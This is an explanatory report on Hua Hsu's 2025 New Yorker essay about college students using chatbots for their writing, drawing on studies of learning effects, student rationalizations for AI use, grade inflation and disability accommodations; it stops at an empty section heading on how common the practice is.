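# Hua Hsu's 2025 New Yorker reporting on how college students use AI for their writing

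## What is the essay, and what kind of evidence does it offer?

"What Happens After A.I. Destroys College Writing?" is a magazine essay by Hua Hsu about how American college students use chatbots for their coursework and how their teachers have responded. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers typed requests with newly generated text. The New Yorker published the essay online on June 30, 2025, according to the reference list in Writing Commons' *Metacognitive Report*, and then printed it in the July 7 and 14 issue as "The End of the Essay." OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so students who were in college in 2025 had had access to a chatbot for most or all of their degree.

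This account of the essay is based on Hsu's WNYC radio interview about it, *What Students Lose When ChatGPT Writes Their Essays* (2025), and on published commentary that quotes or describes the essay, not on the essay's full text.

Hsu is a staff writer at The New Yorker and has been Professor of Literature at Bard College, a small liberal arts college, since 2022. He previously taught at Vassar College. His academic interests include Asian American studies, popular culture and literary nonfiction. His memoir *Stay True* won a Pulitzer Prize in 2023 (Bard College, 2023). He came to this subject as a critic and memoirist who assigns essays, not as an education researcher.

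### Why the take-home essay is exposed

Developers train a language model, the software inside a chatbot, on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and the model builds its answers piece by piece from those predictions. A student who pastes in an essay question gets a complete draft in seconds, and can then ask for a different thesis, a shorter version or a plainer style. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, a survey of students at Middlebury College in Vermont, write that producing such work now takes almost no extra effort. Seth Davis, who teaches argumentation at the University of Pittsburgh, estimates in *AI killed the essay. Up with debate!* (2025) that a B-level paper now takes minutes, and he proposes replacing the essay with classroom debate. Hao (2026), of the research institute at the testing organization ETS, writes in *Detecting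 AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that language models have made good essays so easy to produce that the authorship of submitted work is in doubt.

The take-home essay is more vulnerable to cheating than most assignments because the student writes it alone, over days, and the teacher sees only the finished text. When a student copies from a book or a website, the teacher can look for the source. A chatbot composes new sentences, so there is usually no source to find. Some teachers use AI detectors, software that estimates from a text's style whether a chatbot wrote it, but such an estimate is weak evidence for an accusation.

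Instructors cannot normally see a student's chats with ChatGPT, and a finished essay does not show how it was written. To study when students turn to ChatGPT during an essay and what they do with its answers, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, built a writing environment that included a version of ChatGPT and recorded every keystroke, query and paste. Seventy-seven students used it to write a short essay on a question about automation adapted from a college entrance test. At least half of them sent the chatbot no more than two queries, while a smaller group relied on it heavily.

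Coursework has become more vulnerable to AI since Hsu wrote. Two writing teachers at Drexel University reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now log into a college's course website and complete the coursework. Some bots type at human speed, which defeats software that looks for text arriving all at once. The students Hsu met in 2025 mostly used AI in a simpler way, working from an assignment sheet in a chat window.

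### How Hsu reported it

Hsu told WNYC that he had been talking with college students for some months. The essay opens with two young men at New York University, given the pseudonyms Alex and Eugene, who used chatbots for much of their coursework. Hsu also interviewed teachers, two of whom Krause mentions in *Hua Hsu's "New Yorker" Essay on AI is a Good Reading Assignment*. Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, is among those going back to handwritten exams. Dan Melzer, who directs first-year writing at the University of California, Davis, favors teaching writing as a process of drafts and revisions. Hsu did not say on WNYC how many students he had talked with or how he had found them.

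Interviews like these are good evidence of what students do and why. A student can explain in his own order which program he used, for which class, and what he did with the result, and the interviewer can keep asking about his reasons. Interviews also preserve tone, which matters a great deal when the subject is something like cheating. Hsu asked many of the undergraduates how they would feel if a paper from ChatGPT got a lower grade than they thought it deserved. Many of them, he said, seemed less attached to their work than he had been to his at their age, which a questionnaire would probably have missed.

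Students' accounts of their own conduct need checking, and Hsu's method gave him limited means to do it. For a later study, *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities about AI and their writing assignments, and also asked for their chat logs, syllabi and final essays. A few students said that using AI was acceptable as long as they did not copy and paste. When the researchers compared the essays with the logs, they found pasted text, and two of the students had not realized they had done it. Fifteen of the 20 shifted from one justification to another during an interview of about an hour, and some admitted that they had not considered the ethics until someone asked. A magazine quotation may therefore be accurate without being the student's settled view.

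Hsu is a professor in his late forties, which may have affected what students were willing to tell him. In *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four research universities, using trained undergraduates as interviewers because they expected students to hold back in front of faculty or graduate students. The interviews suggest that this precaution was sensible. Most of the students hid their AI use from instructors and classmates, and one described switching browser tabs whenever his professor walked behind him. Hsu was not grading Alex or Eugene, though, and the invented names gave them some of the protection that a research study would have offered. Both were frank with him. Students' reserve toward a professor may have kept some from talking to Hsu at all, but it did not keep heavy AI use out of the essay.

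Hsu's interviews cannot establish how common AI use is. He acknowledged on WNYC that he knew of no firm statistics, and his impression that nearly everyone uses the tools came from conversation. Students are not much better placed to judge. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes asked students to guess how many of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. The average guess was 65.2 percent, while the measured share who used it at least a few times a month was 61.6 percent. The error was small, but nearly every group of students overestimated, and the groups that used AI least tended to overestimate the most. A reporter who hears from many students that everybody uses AI is therefore hearing this overestimate as well as facts about actual use.

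The choice of students skews the evidence in the same direction. When the WNYC host Brian Lehrer introduced Alex and Eugene, he observed that magazine writers open with a striking case. Hsu remarked that people over 40 or 50 can find such stories horrifying because the students in them take the most extreme shortcuts possible. Yet he also called the two young men typical college students. An interviewer can fairly say that about their ambitions and temperament, but a claim about how much work students in general hand over to a chatbot needs a sample, which Hsu did not have.

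### Where Hsu stands

Hsu acknowledged on the radio that he teaches at a very small school, where a class can have a real back-and-forth about these tools. He imagined that such nuances would get lost in a lecture to 500 or 700 students. In a passage of the essay that Krause quotes, Hsu similarly admits that a Bard student is more likely to turn in a big paper a year late than to take a dishonorable shortcut.

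Hsu's subject, literature, also sets him apart. In the Middlebury survey, 82.5 percent of all students used AI for academic purposes, but only 53.8 percent of literature majors did. If Bard is anything like Middlebury, a literature professor who judged by the majors in his own department would underestimate how many students use AI. Hsu corrects for this by opening with two students from outside his own college who are interested in business and accounting. He may overcorrect, since students who see a humanities course as an obstacle have the most reason to use AI to do the work.

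Hsu liked Alex and Eugene, and some readers' hostility toward them seems to have surprised him. He told WNYC that, remembering what he had not wanted to do in college, he could not say categorically that today's students are far lazier than he was. This sympathy probably helped his reporting, because people explain themselves more fully to someone who is not looking to blame them. But he also believes that education exists to produce people, not a workforce, and that chatbots are short-circuiting something college is supposed to do. He thought the panic over students was partly justified, and wanted more of the worry directed at AI in society generally. His account of what students did is therefore reporting, but his account of what they lost by it also reflects his views as an English professor, and the interviews alone cannot settle whether he is right.

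### How readers took it

Steven Krause, who teaches writing at Eastern Michigan University, expected to hate Hsu's essay when he saw the online headline, but after reading it he planned to assign it to his own students. It won him over because Hsu did not portray students as constant cheaters or their teachers as hopelessly out of touch. Krause thought some of the students were plainly cheating, but that many were not, or probably not, and that a few used AI as a study aid in ways he tries to teach. In a separate bibliographic note, he says neither of the essay's titles fits, since he does not think Hsu expects AI to end or destroy writing.

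Other readers disagreed about the essay's mood. An editor at Longreads (2025), a site that recommends long magazine pieces, found in it the despair and helplessness of other educators, and listed it beside a New York magazine report titled "Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College." The reviewer behind Last Week's New Yorker Review (2025), a newsletter that rates each issue, thought Hsu meticulously avoided alarmism, but had become so absorbed in the daily reality of teaching, such as whether to bring back handwritten exams, that people outside universities might lose interest. That complaint is about the faculty half of the essay, not the student interviews.

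Krause's one regret was that Hsu gave no citations for the studies he mentions, and Krause thought of having his students track them down as an exercise. Without citations, readers cannot easily check the research behind the essay's claims about how AI affects learning. Citations matter less for the student interviews, which have no publication to cite, but these are hard to check because the names are invented. Inventing names was a reasonable way to get candid answers, but it leaves readers dependent on Hsu's account of what the two students told him.

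The sharpest criticism came from the blogger Michael Leddy, two days after the essay went online. In *AI and college writing*, Leddy (2025) found many anecdotes and little of the rethinking of higher education's purpose that the magazine had promised in its subheading. As a complaint about the argument, this does not undermine the reporting, since anecdotes can be sound evidence of what particular people did. Leddy also objected to a suggestion in the essay that AI might help students learn faster. He argued that it instead speeds up the making of a product to turn in for a grade, citing a student Hsu had interviewed who had used Claude for two papers and could not state the thesis of either. One student's admission cannot show how chatbots affect learning in general, but it is evidence against treating a finished paper, or its grade, as a sign that the student learned something.

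## How did the students use AI for their coursework?

Alex, one of the two New York University students who open the essay, was studying accounting and taking an art history class. He had once hoped to make art himself, Hsu told WNYC, but had settled on something he thought more practical, and the class did not interest him. He had Claude and ChatGPT do most of the work, maybe 90 percent by Hsu's estimate, and told Hsu that he had retained very little.

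The 90 percent is Hsu's rough estimate for classes Alex did not care about, not for his whole degree. Hsu did not say on the radio how Alex handled his accounting courses. In the host's summary, Alex and Eugene used AI all the time, for essays, e-mails and even application materials. Hsu added that both had worked hard to streamline away whatever they did not want to do, but he gave details only for Alex.

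The student who could not state the thesis of either of his two Claude papers earned an A- and a B+ for them, according to Leddy. He probably had not read the papers carefully before turning them in.

Other students Hsu interviewed used chatbots more modestly. Krause mentions some who studied with AI and one who used it more or less like Google. The summary of KQED's *What A.I. Means for College Writing*, a later radio interview with Hsu, describes a similar range, from students who use AI to organize ideas or polish phrasing to students who have it complete entire assignments.

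### Automation and augmentation

Students used AI for automation, which means having the chatbot do the work, such as drafting an essay. Alex's art history work and the two papers written with Claude are examples. So are e-mails and applications that a chatbot drafts, although less learning is at stake because they aren't assigned as exercises. Students also used AI for augmentation, which means working with the chatbot, such as by searching for information, studying, or asking it to explain a concept.

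Some practices are harder to classify. Revising a draft in response to a chatbot's comments is augmentation, but a chatbot that rewrites the draft has taken over part of the writing. Outlines are disputed. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Using AI Without (Really) Cheating* (2025), a podcast episode, lists outlining and brainstorming among students' everyday uses, while Leddy puts an AI outline in the same class as an AI essay. He has a point when the chatbot supplies the argument, since deciding what to argue is much of the work of an essay, but his objection is weaker when the student already has the points and wants help ordering them.

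A listener with dysgraphia, a disability that makes writing difficult, texted WNYC about another borderline case. The listener felt that instructors in two earlier degree programs had graded grammar rather than knowledge. In a later master's program, a chatbot did some of the writing, which the listener said finally let them show what they already knew.

### Project managers

Hsu said on WNYC that students feel little attachment to their papers because they see themselves as project managers or collaborators. He was answering a caller, Sarah, who had recently finished a second degree. She had written her own papers almost to the end of the program, and was dismayed to realize that many of her professors were grading them with AI. Hsu contrasted current undergraduates with Sarah, who had earned her first degree in the 2000s, which makes the difference sound generational.

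How a person produced the work seems to matter too. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared participants who wrote code with and without AI. Those who had AI claimed 45 percent ownership of the code they submitted, compared with 81 percent for those who worked alone. Only 7 percent of the AI group considered themselves the full primary author, and 38 percent gave that role to ChatGPT. Essay writers may react similarly. *PAUSE* (2026) summarizes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written, much like the student with the two papers. The experiment was small, and Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of its results in *Comment on: Your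 Brain on ChatGPT*.

The term "project manager" also overstates what some of these students did. A manager is supposed to understand the project and check the result, and a student who cannot state his paper's thesis has done neither.

### An experiment on learning

Alex can say that he retained little of his art history, but not how much he would have retained if he had done the work himself. Researchers need a comparison group to answer that kind of question. Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 Middlebury undergraduates in spring 2025, shortly before Hsu's essay appeared, and reported it in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

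Each student received one of three technical topics: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Only randomly chosen students could use AI, and they had a ChatGPT account already open on their computers. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they returned for a ten-question test and a new essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers had not told them to expect more tests, and none of them had studied since the first session.

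Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, with the others averaging 50 percent. Graders who did not know which group a student was in also gave the AI group's second essays somewhat higher marks. About 30 percent of the students allowed to use AI did not use it, so the gain for actual users was probably larger. Contractor and Reyes estimate it at 10.4 points on the first test and 5.5 on the second.

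Both gains are somewhat uncertain. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules by looking up answers during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the 7.2-point gain. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but if AI made no difference, a gap of 3.9 points or more in either direction would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100.

Students differed widely in how they used ChatGPT. A research assistant read the saved conversations and classified 61 percent of the AI users as augmentation users, 9 percent as automation users and 27 percent as mixed; the rest had only off-topic conversations. In a typical automation case, the student pasted in the essay question, received a complete essay, edited it lightly and asked for a word count.

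The table compares each group with the students who had no AI. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary among students. For scale, Contractor and Reyes cite a review in which the median educational program raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations.

| Type of use | Students | First essay, with AI | First test | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later |
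|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 7 | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Mixed | 20 | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Augmentation | 46 | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.24 |

Automation users turned in by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage was gone. The drop in their essay scores is hard to explain by chance. Their second test score is less informative because, with seven students, the true difference could be well above or below zero.

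Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so this comparison is not randomized, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Five of the seven automation users were men, for instance, and as a group they knew more about their topic at the start than the augmentation users did. The sorting is also uncertain. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model label the same conversations, it classified 18 students as automation users instead of 7.

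One conversation they present as augmentation shows why the labels are hard to apply. The student asked ChatGPT for the main technical challenges of CRISPR, then which challenge was most important to address first, then what approaches were promising. These questions closely match the parts of one of the experiment's essay questions. The student may have written every sentence of the essay, but ChatGPT had supplied a judgment the student was supposed to make.

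Experiments that assign how learners use AI provide better evidence that the type of use matters. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners toward augmentation while others used the same AI tool more freely. In four of them, the steered learners did better on later tests. In one of the six experiments, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high school students either ordinary GPT-4 or a version instructed to withhold direct answers. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without AI, but did worse on the exam, which they took without the tool. Students with the restricted version did about as well on the exam as those without AI, so augmentation prevented the loss but didn't raise exam scores.

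### What this means for Alex

The experiment makes Alex's account more believable, because the students who, like him, had AI do the work showed no measurable lasting benefit from their excellent essays. There is also some reason to trust his judgment of how little he retained, since people who have just used AI on a task seem to have a fair idea of how much it taught them. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their second test score, or would have changed it, those who had been allowed to use it guessed a gain of 3.0 points on average, close to the measured 3.9, while those who had worked without it guessed 25.5.

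Contractor and Reyes also offer an explanation that fits Alex well. Before chatbots, even students who cared only about grades learned something, because a good grade required reading, searching and writing. If a chatbot can write a good enough essay, they can get the grade without that work. Alex had no interest in art history that would have kept him reading once his grade no longer depended on it.

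On average, however, access to an ordinary chatbot helped students learn. Mixed users, who had ChatGPT write some of the text but also asked it to explain things, did at least as well on both tests as those who used it only for augmentation. The groups were too small to prove that having AI draft a paragraph is harmless, but the result suggests that students can still learn the subject when AI does some of the writing.

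The experiment also differs from Alex's situation because its students had little reason to finish early. Most used the full 35 minutes, with little else to do in the lab, and correct answers earned them tickets in a cash lottery. Alex used chatbots to avoid spending time on art history. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, the AI group finished sooner and did better on the task but remembered less, both immediately and at a later follow-up. AI may therefore help a student learn more per hour but still leave him knowing less if he studies for far fewer hours. Contractor and Reyes raise the same caveat about their own findings.

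### Students who mostly study with AI

Reporters who asked students about AI in general, rather than about essays, heard more about using it to supplement their own work. In 2025 The Chronicle of Higher Education, a newspaper about colleges, asked more than 100 students how they used AI. According to the University of Virginia's summary of the newspaper's *These Students Use AI A Lot — But Not to Cheat*, many treat it as an all-purpose study tool. Some used it to make up for a poorly taught course or to manage a learning disability. Others valued its speed because they were taking a full course load while working 20 or more hours a week at paid jobs. Published accounts of the newspaper's podcast episode on the subject add that students used AI to make practice quizzes and to explain concepts their professor had skimmed over.

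These accounts help correct the impression left by Alex and Eugene, but they depend on what students chose to tell a newspaper. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes could compare students' answers with their saved conversations. Among students allowed to use AI, 17 percent said they had used it for drafting, but 29 percent had done so in their conversations. The gap was smaller for explaining concepts, at 46 percent in the answers and 56 percent in the conversations. If the Chronicle's students underreported drafting in the same way, they used AI for it more often than the article suggests.

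Other findings are mixed. OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT and so has an interest in the findings, published a student's interviews with more than 50 classmates at Cal Poly, a public university in California. He found that nearly all of them used ChatGPT, but rejected the assumption that they were using it to cheat. McQuiston (2025) describes research at the University of Southern California which found that most students used AI for quick answers unless a professor directed them toward deeper uses. Undergraduates surveyed by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* reported using AI extensively, both for tasks likely to help learning and for tasks likely to harm it.

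Some students also use AI to answer questions in class. *AI and answers* (2025), a later post on Leddy's blog, quotes the Chronicle's Beth McMurtrie on research at University College Dublin. Students there said that when a professor asked the class a question, one of them might type it into ChatGPT and post the answer to a group chat, and someone would then say it aloud. The professor would probably notice only a silence and then a raised hand.

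## Why did students think it acceptable, and where did help become cheating?

Brian Lehrer, reading from the essay on WNYC, quoted Alex's verdict on his art history work: "Of course, this is cheating." In the transcript, the quotation also includes a remark that it may be more complex than paying someone $100 to write an essay, though that remark may be Lehrer's own.

Another student was more lenient about a friend who had used AI to write an art history essay. "It's cheating, but I don't think it's, like, cheating," he told Hsu, in a passage that Longreads quotes. He reasoned that the friend only had to meet a requirement and had no plans to become a literary scholar. The friend sounds like Alex, but Longreads does not name him.

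The student seems to mean that his friend broke a rule but did nothing seriously wrong. According to *Psychological Determinants of Academic Integrity in the Use of Generative AI* (2026), a review of research, students often draw a similar line between serious cheating and subtler practices, such as having AI rewrite a passage or supply ideas without telling the teacher. The friend's essay went beyond these subtler practices, but the student excused it because the course did not matter to his friend.

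### The reasons Hsu heard

Hsu took the complaint about requirements seriously. He told WNYC that quite a few people had suggested to him that colleges rethink them, since a student like Alex sees no need for a well-rounded education. Hsu found abolishing requirements somewhat extreme because it would make college even more vocational. A listener texted that learning things outside one's major is the point of a liberal education. Even if a requirement is bad and should be changed, an essay written by a chatbot is not the student's own, and the college still gives him credit as if he had done the work.

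Students also saw AI as one more tool. Hsu said that people who grew up with Google and the writing-correction program Grammarly tend to regard ChatGPT as an extension of both. In the essay he contrasts them with people over forty, who compared the technology's effects to the way GPS has weakened our sense of place. The students' view is understandable, because software has corrected their sentences for years and there was no obvious moment when it began doing too much.

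A third reason was that shortcuts left students more time for work they cared about. Lehrer sympathized, saying he might have used AI to get through zoology so he could concentrate on psychology, sociology and media studies. This is probably the most appealing of the three reasons, but its appeal depends on how the student uses the time, and one student whom Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted to spend it with a girlfriend.

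### Is it plagiarism?

When a WNYC listener asked whether using AI is plagiarism, Hsu thought the answer was complicated. In the older sense, he said, plagiarism meant paying someone to write the paper or copying from a source, then passing the text off as your own. With a chatbot there is often no original, and a generous observer might call the result a collaboration. Hsu still thought there was probably "a considerable amount of dishonesty baked into it." Students who take shortcuts feel some "moral friction," he said, but not enough to stop them.

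Hsu is right that the lack of a copied original does not settle whether using a chatbot is cheating. A student who submits an essay bought from a ghostwriter deceives the teacher about who did the work, even though the ghostwriter agreed to the sale and loses nothing by it. A student who submits a chatbot's essay as his own deceives the teacher in the same way.

### Twenty-three rationalizations

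A rationalization is a reason a person gives for why a questionable act is acceptable. Kim and colleagues made the most detailed study of students' rationalizations for using AI. They interviewed 20 undergraduates, all of whom used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes. Only 14 shared a course's AI policy, and only five shared a final essay. The researchers used these documents and the chat logs to prepare questions for each student, then sorted the justifications they heard into 23 rationalizations in six classes.

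| Class | The student's reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Victimless behavior | Nobody is harmed | The text was not another person's idea, so using it is not theft |
| Minimal AI contribution | The chatbot did nothing important | The assignment was only busywork |
| Ex ante contribution | The student supplied the essential part beforehand | The student wrote the prompts, and the chatbot wrote the essay |
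| Post hoc contribution | The student made the text their own afterward | The student paraphrased the chatbot's essay sentence by sentence |
| Responsibility denial | Everyone does it, or the teacher is to blame | Instructors never look at the assignments |
| Perceived benefit | The result justifies the method | Four hours of work now take 30 minutes |

The reasons Hsu heard fit this scheme well. Dismissing a course as a requirement is close to the busywork rationalization, the most common in the study. The comparison with Google and Grammarly also falls under minimal AI contribution. Saving time is a perceived benefit, which students often mentioned together with busywork. Students who see themselves as project managers claim an ex ante contribution, since they gave the instructions.

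Alex is harder to classify because he admitted he was cheating. Some of the 20 students were equally frank. One said using AI against a teacher's explicit instructions, without citing it, was "definitely unethical, even though I still do it." Another had set ethical concerns aside because of a major exam. A third, whose teacher had banned AI completely, wanted to obey her but kept using it, and said the ban only created moral conflict. Hsu's phrase "moral friction" fits all three, although only the third seems to have found the friction painful.

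Some students who argued that paraphrasing made a text their own still ran it through an AI detector before submitting it. This suggests they did not expect their teachers to accept the argument.

Kim and colleagues conclude that students often find reasons for their AI use after the fact. Interviews about finished assignments cannot show what students were thinking while they wrote, but some students' admissions support this conclusion. If Hsu's students were similar, their reasons may better explain why they accept their AI use than why they began it. Refuting those reasons might then do little to change what they do.

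### Five versions of the rule

Students may also disagree about what counts as cheating because they are following different rules. Kim and colleagues found that the rule for a single course can differ between the teacher's intention, the written policy, the student's understanding of that policy, the student's own view of what is acceptable, and the student's behavior.

A teacher's intentions, the written policy, students' understanding of it, and what students actually do can all differ. One of the researchers, who teaches, had to run a course several times before writing a policy that matched their intentions. One student's syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas, which the student took as permission to copy and paste its text. Other students understood that their teacher had banned AI but thought the ban unrealistic, so they followed their own rule. Another teacher allowed AI if students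 attached their prompts, but one student attached only the first few, fearing that 25 screenshots would make a bad impression.

The student who held back prompts was hiding something, but the one who misread the syllabus may have made an honest mistake. AI-assisted cheating here means using a chatbot on coursework in a way the student knows may be against the rules, so it excludes unknowing violations. In *ChatGPT bans evolve into ‘AI literacy’ as colleges scramble*, Gecker (2025) describes a student at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote an assignment in his native language and had a program translate it into English. He did not realize that the program had also altered his wording, which an AI detector then flagged.

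### One essay, step by step

Suppose a college course assigns an essay on social class in *The Great Gatsby*, Gecker's example of a typical assignment. The syllabus permits chatbots only for brainstorming, and only if students disclose it. The teacher wants students to practice building an argument from the novel. One student uses a chatbot at every stage and doesn't tell the teacher. Her essay can fail four standards: disclosure, the course's rule on permitted uses, learning and authorship.

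When the student uses AI to brainstorm, she asks for ideas and gets a list, with examples and quotations from the novel. The course permits this, but she has already broken the disclosure standard by not reporting it. If she has read the novel and chooses critically among the ideas, she loses little practice and the essay is still hers.

The chatbot ends its answer by offering to outline a paragraph or draft an introduction, and the student asks for a full outline. This breaks the course rule, which allows AI only for brainstorming. It also breaks the learning standard, because the chatbot has built the argument she was supposed to make herself. She may still feel that the essay is her own, since she will write every sentence.

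*Edited draft.* She writes the essay from the outline and asks the chatbot to improve it. If the chatbot lists weaknesses and she fixes them, the sentences are still hers. If it rewrites her paragraphs and she submits the result, she has broken the authorship standard too, because neither the argument nor the wording is mainly her work.

If she instead asks a chatbot for the whole essay and submits it, she breaks all four standards. Disclosing that a chatbot wrote it would satisfy only one of them.

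Her first question would have broken the rules of a course that banned AI completely, but the outline might have been part of the assignment in a course that required AI. The University of California, Berkeley has given its faculty sample syllabus statements for courses that ban AI, require it, or allow some use. She would have missed the same practice even if her syllabus had been more permissive.

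In Public Seminar's *What If Using AI Isn’t Cheating* (2025), the historian Claire Potter quotes an example from Meghan O'Rourke, who edits The Yale Review and teaches writing at Yale, in which each step leads easily to the next. A student asks a chatbot for a summary of an unread text, then for an outline. The chatbot next offers to add passages and transitions or even draft the opening paragraphs, and the student has to actively resist. Kim and colleagues also write of a slippery slope, but they mean mainly that students can rationalize every degree of AI use, from fixing grammar to submitting a generated essay.

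Petrova (2026), in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint*, reports on a study of college writing classes that gave students both permission to use AI and guidance. The students mostly used it for brainstorming and research, not to write whole essays. Students without guidance, in a course they care less about, might show less restraint.

The early steps confuse even careful students. Lily Brown, a psychology major whom Gecker interviewed, used ChatGPT to outline papers and summarize philosophy readings, and wondered whether either was cheating. Her syllabi prohibited using AI to write essays or "form thoughts," which may or may not rule out outlining. Students told Gecker that they often avoid asking because admitting to any AI use could mark them as cheaters. Many teachers don't raise the subject either, and more than half of the students in Krause's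 informal poll of his own classes said that their other professors had said nothing about AI. This confusion is a fair excuse for someone like Brown, but not for a student who submits a generated essay as his own and himself calls it cheating.

### Does anyone get hurt?

Some of the students Kim and colleagues interviewed argued that AI text has no human author to steal from. One added that a student who uses it hurts himself more than his teacher or anyone else.

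Using AI for homework can do students considerable harm. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) summarizes a working paper by Stromberg, Lei and Wu, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. AI raised their homework scores by 18 percent and cut homework time by about a third, but their scores on closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. This finding may not apply to undergraduates, and AI use need not have this effect. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the students who used AI to explain things were still ahead a week later.

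Using AI to write an essay can harm other people, even if an adult's learning is his own business. Teachers rely on students' work to see what the students need help with, and they waste their effort when they comment on a chatbot's essay. Classmates can lose as well. One student complained to Kim and colleagues that people who generated their work without even checking it got higher grades.

AI can also make grades less informative. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analyzed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas. He used syllabi from just before ChatGPT's release to measure how much of each course was writing and coding, the tasks AI does best. After the release, the share of A grades rose by an estimated 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of these tasks than in a course with none. The typical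 effect was much smaller, because writing and coding made up only about a quarter of the tasks in the average course.

Grades rose mainly in courses where homework counted heavily toward the grade. If students had learned more, their grades should have risen in courses that relied on supervised exams too. Employers therefore learn less than they used to from an A in a homework-heavy course, even when the student earned it without AI. One student's generated essay adds almost nothing to this problem, but the same is true of most individual acts of cheating.

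### Just another tool?

A WNYC listener compared using AI for an essay to using a forklift at the gym, where people lift weights for the exercise, not because the weights need lifting. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had used the same analogy in a talk at Princeton in March 2025, and Leddy cites it against Hsu. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview published by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang explains that a student is like an athlete who does not yet know which sport he will play. Essays are strength training for the brain, so the student's effort matters, not the finished assignment.

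The analogy is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT is only a tool, since a forklift is also a tool, and an excellent one in a warehouse. Whether a student should use a tool depends on whether it does the part of the work that the assignment is meant to teach. The comparison with Grammarly also does little to support the students' view, because Grammarly can now rewrite whole sentences and some teachers forbid it.

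But Chiang goes too far in calling generative AI largely incompatible with the purpose of education. A chatbot can also explain a difficult concept or quiz a student before an exam, which is more like coaching than lifting the weight for the student. Some students in Kim and colleagues' study similarly compared chatbots to the tutors at a college writing center. The comparison is fair when the chatbot suggests how to develop an idea, but one student used the comparison to defend having ChatGPT write the expanded text, which a good tutor would leave to the student.

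### When the teacher uses AI too

Sarah, the WNYC caller whose professors were grading with AI, made the strongest case for the busywork argument. She sometimes had 50 or more assignments a week. In one paper she deliberately put two contrasting things side by side, and she got AI feedback that it was a disjointed phrase. She said writing with care felt useless when no one was going to read the result.

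Other students have had similar experiences. In *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it*, Hill (2025) describes a student at Southern New Hampshire University whose professor accidentally posted, alongside her grade, a ChatGPT exchange in which the professor asked for "really nice feedback" on her essay. The professor said that she did read the essays and used ChatGPT only as a guide. Hill also covers a dispute at Northeastern University that Hsu misremembered on the radio. The student there complained mainly about lecture notes made with AI, not grading, and the university refused to refund the student's tuition.

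Potter argues that colleges themselves treat essays as products. Teachers specify a page length and a citation style, grade against a checklist, and use the result to move students toward a degree. She asks why students would not respond by writing what amounts to a memo.

These are good reasons for colleges to assign less work and read more of what students write. They are a weaker defense of the student, because writing can be useful practice even when the feedback is poor. Students also tend to call whatever does not interest them "busywork." The student who admitted to acting unethically used AI most in classes they only wanted to pass. Sarah wanted someone to read her work, so her complaint does not really support students who would rather not write.

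### Students with disabilities

The WNYC listener with dysgraphia had a better argument than any of these. If a course is meant to test knowledge of its subject and a disability keeps a student from putting that knowledge into writing, help with the writing makes the grade more accurate.

*Exploring the affordances of generative AI in academic writing* (Zhao, Chen and Cox, 2025), a survey of 124 students with disabilities at the University of Sheffield in England, gives this argument some support. The students said AI helped them understand material, express their ideas and plan their work, but did little for low motivation or trouble managing time. The survey went to all the roughly 7,200 students registered with the university's disability service, but fewer than 2 percent replied, and those who already found AI useful may have been more likely to reply.

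Disability does not justify every use, however. In a writing course, the teacher may be testing the student's ability to compose sentences. The University of Oxford's *Use of AI in common Disabled Students’ Allowance Assistive Technology (AT) software* (2026) sorts programs into three levels by how much new content they create. "AI-light" programs convert or support what a student already has, for example by turning speech into text. "AI-medium" programs restructure the student's own material, such as lecture recordings, and "AI-heavy" programs produce new academic text or ideas.

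Even these lines are hard to draw consistently. Oxford gives different ratings to two programs that summarize articles a student supplies, medium for one and heavy for the other. But a student who agrees with the college in advance to use such software has met both the disclosure requirement and the course rule. Alex had no comparable claim, because a lack of interest kept him from doing his art history work.

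## How common was the practice?

Hsu knew of no firm statistics on AI use among college students, but he told WNYC that "it seems as though everyone is using it in some capacity." He saw no signs of that use slowing down.

"Everyone is using it" can mean that students use AI at all, that they submit text a chatbot wrote, or that they knowingly break a rule. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a theorem uses AI but submits none of its text. A student who submits a generated draft in a course that allows it breaks no rule. Someone who gets the answers to a take-home quiz from a chatbot may break a rule without submitting any generated prose. Researchers have measured all three, and the results differ widely.

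### Using AI at all

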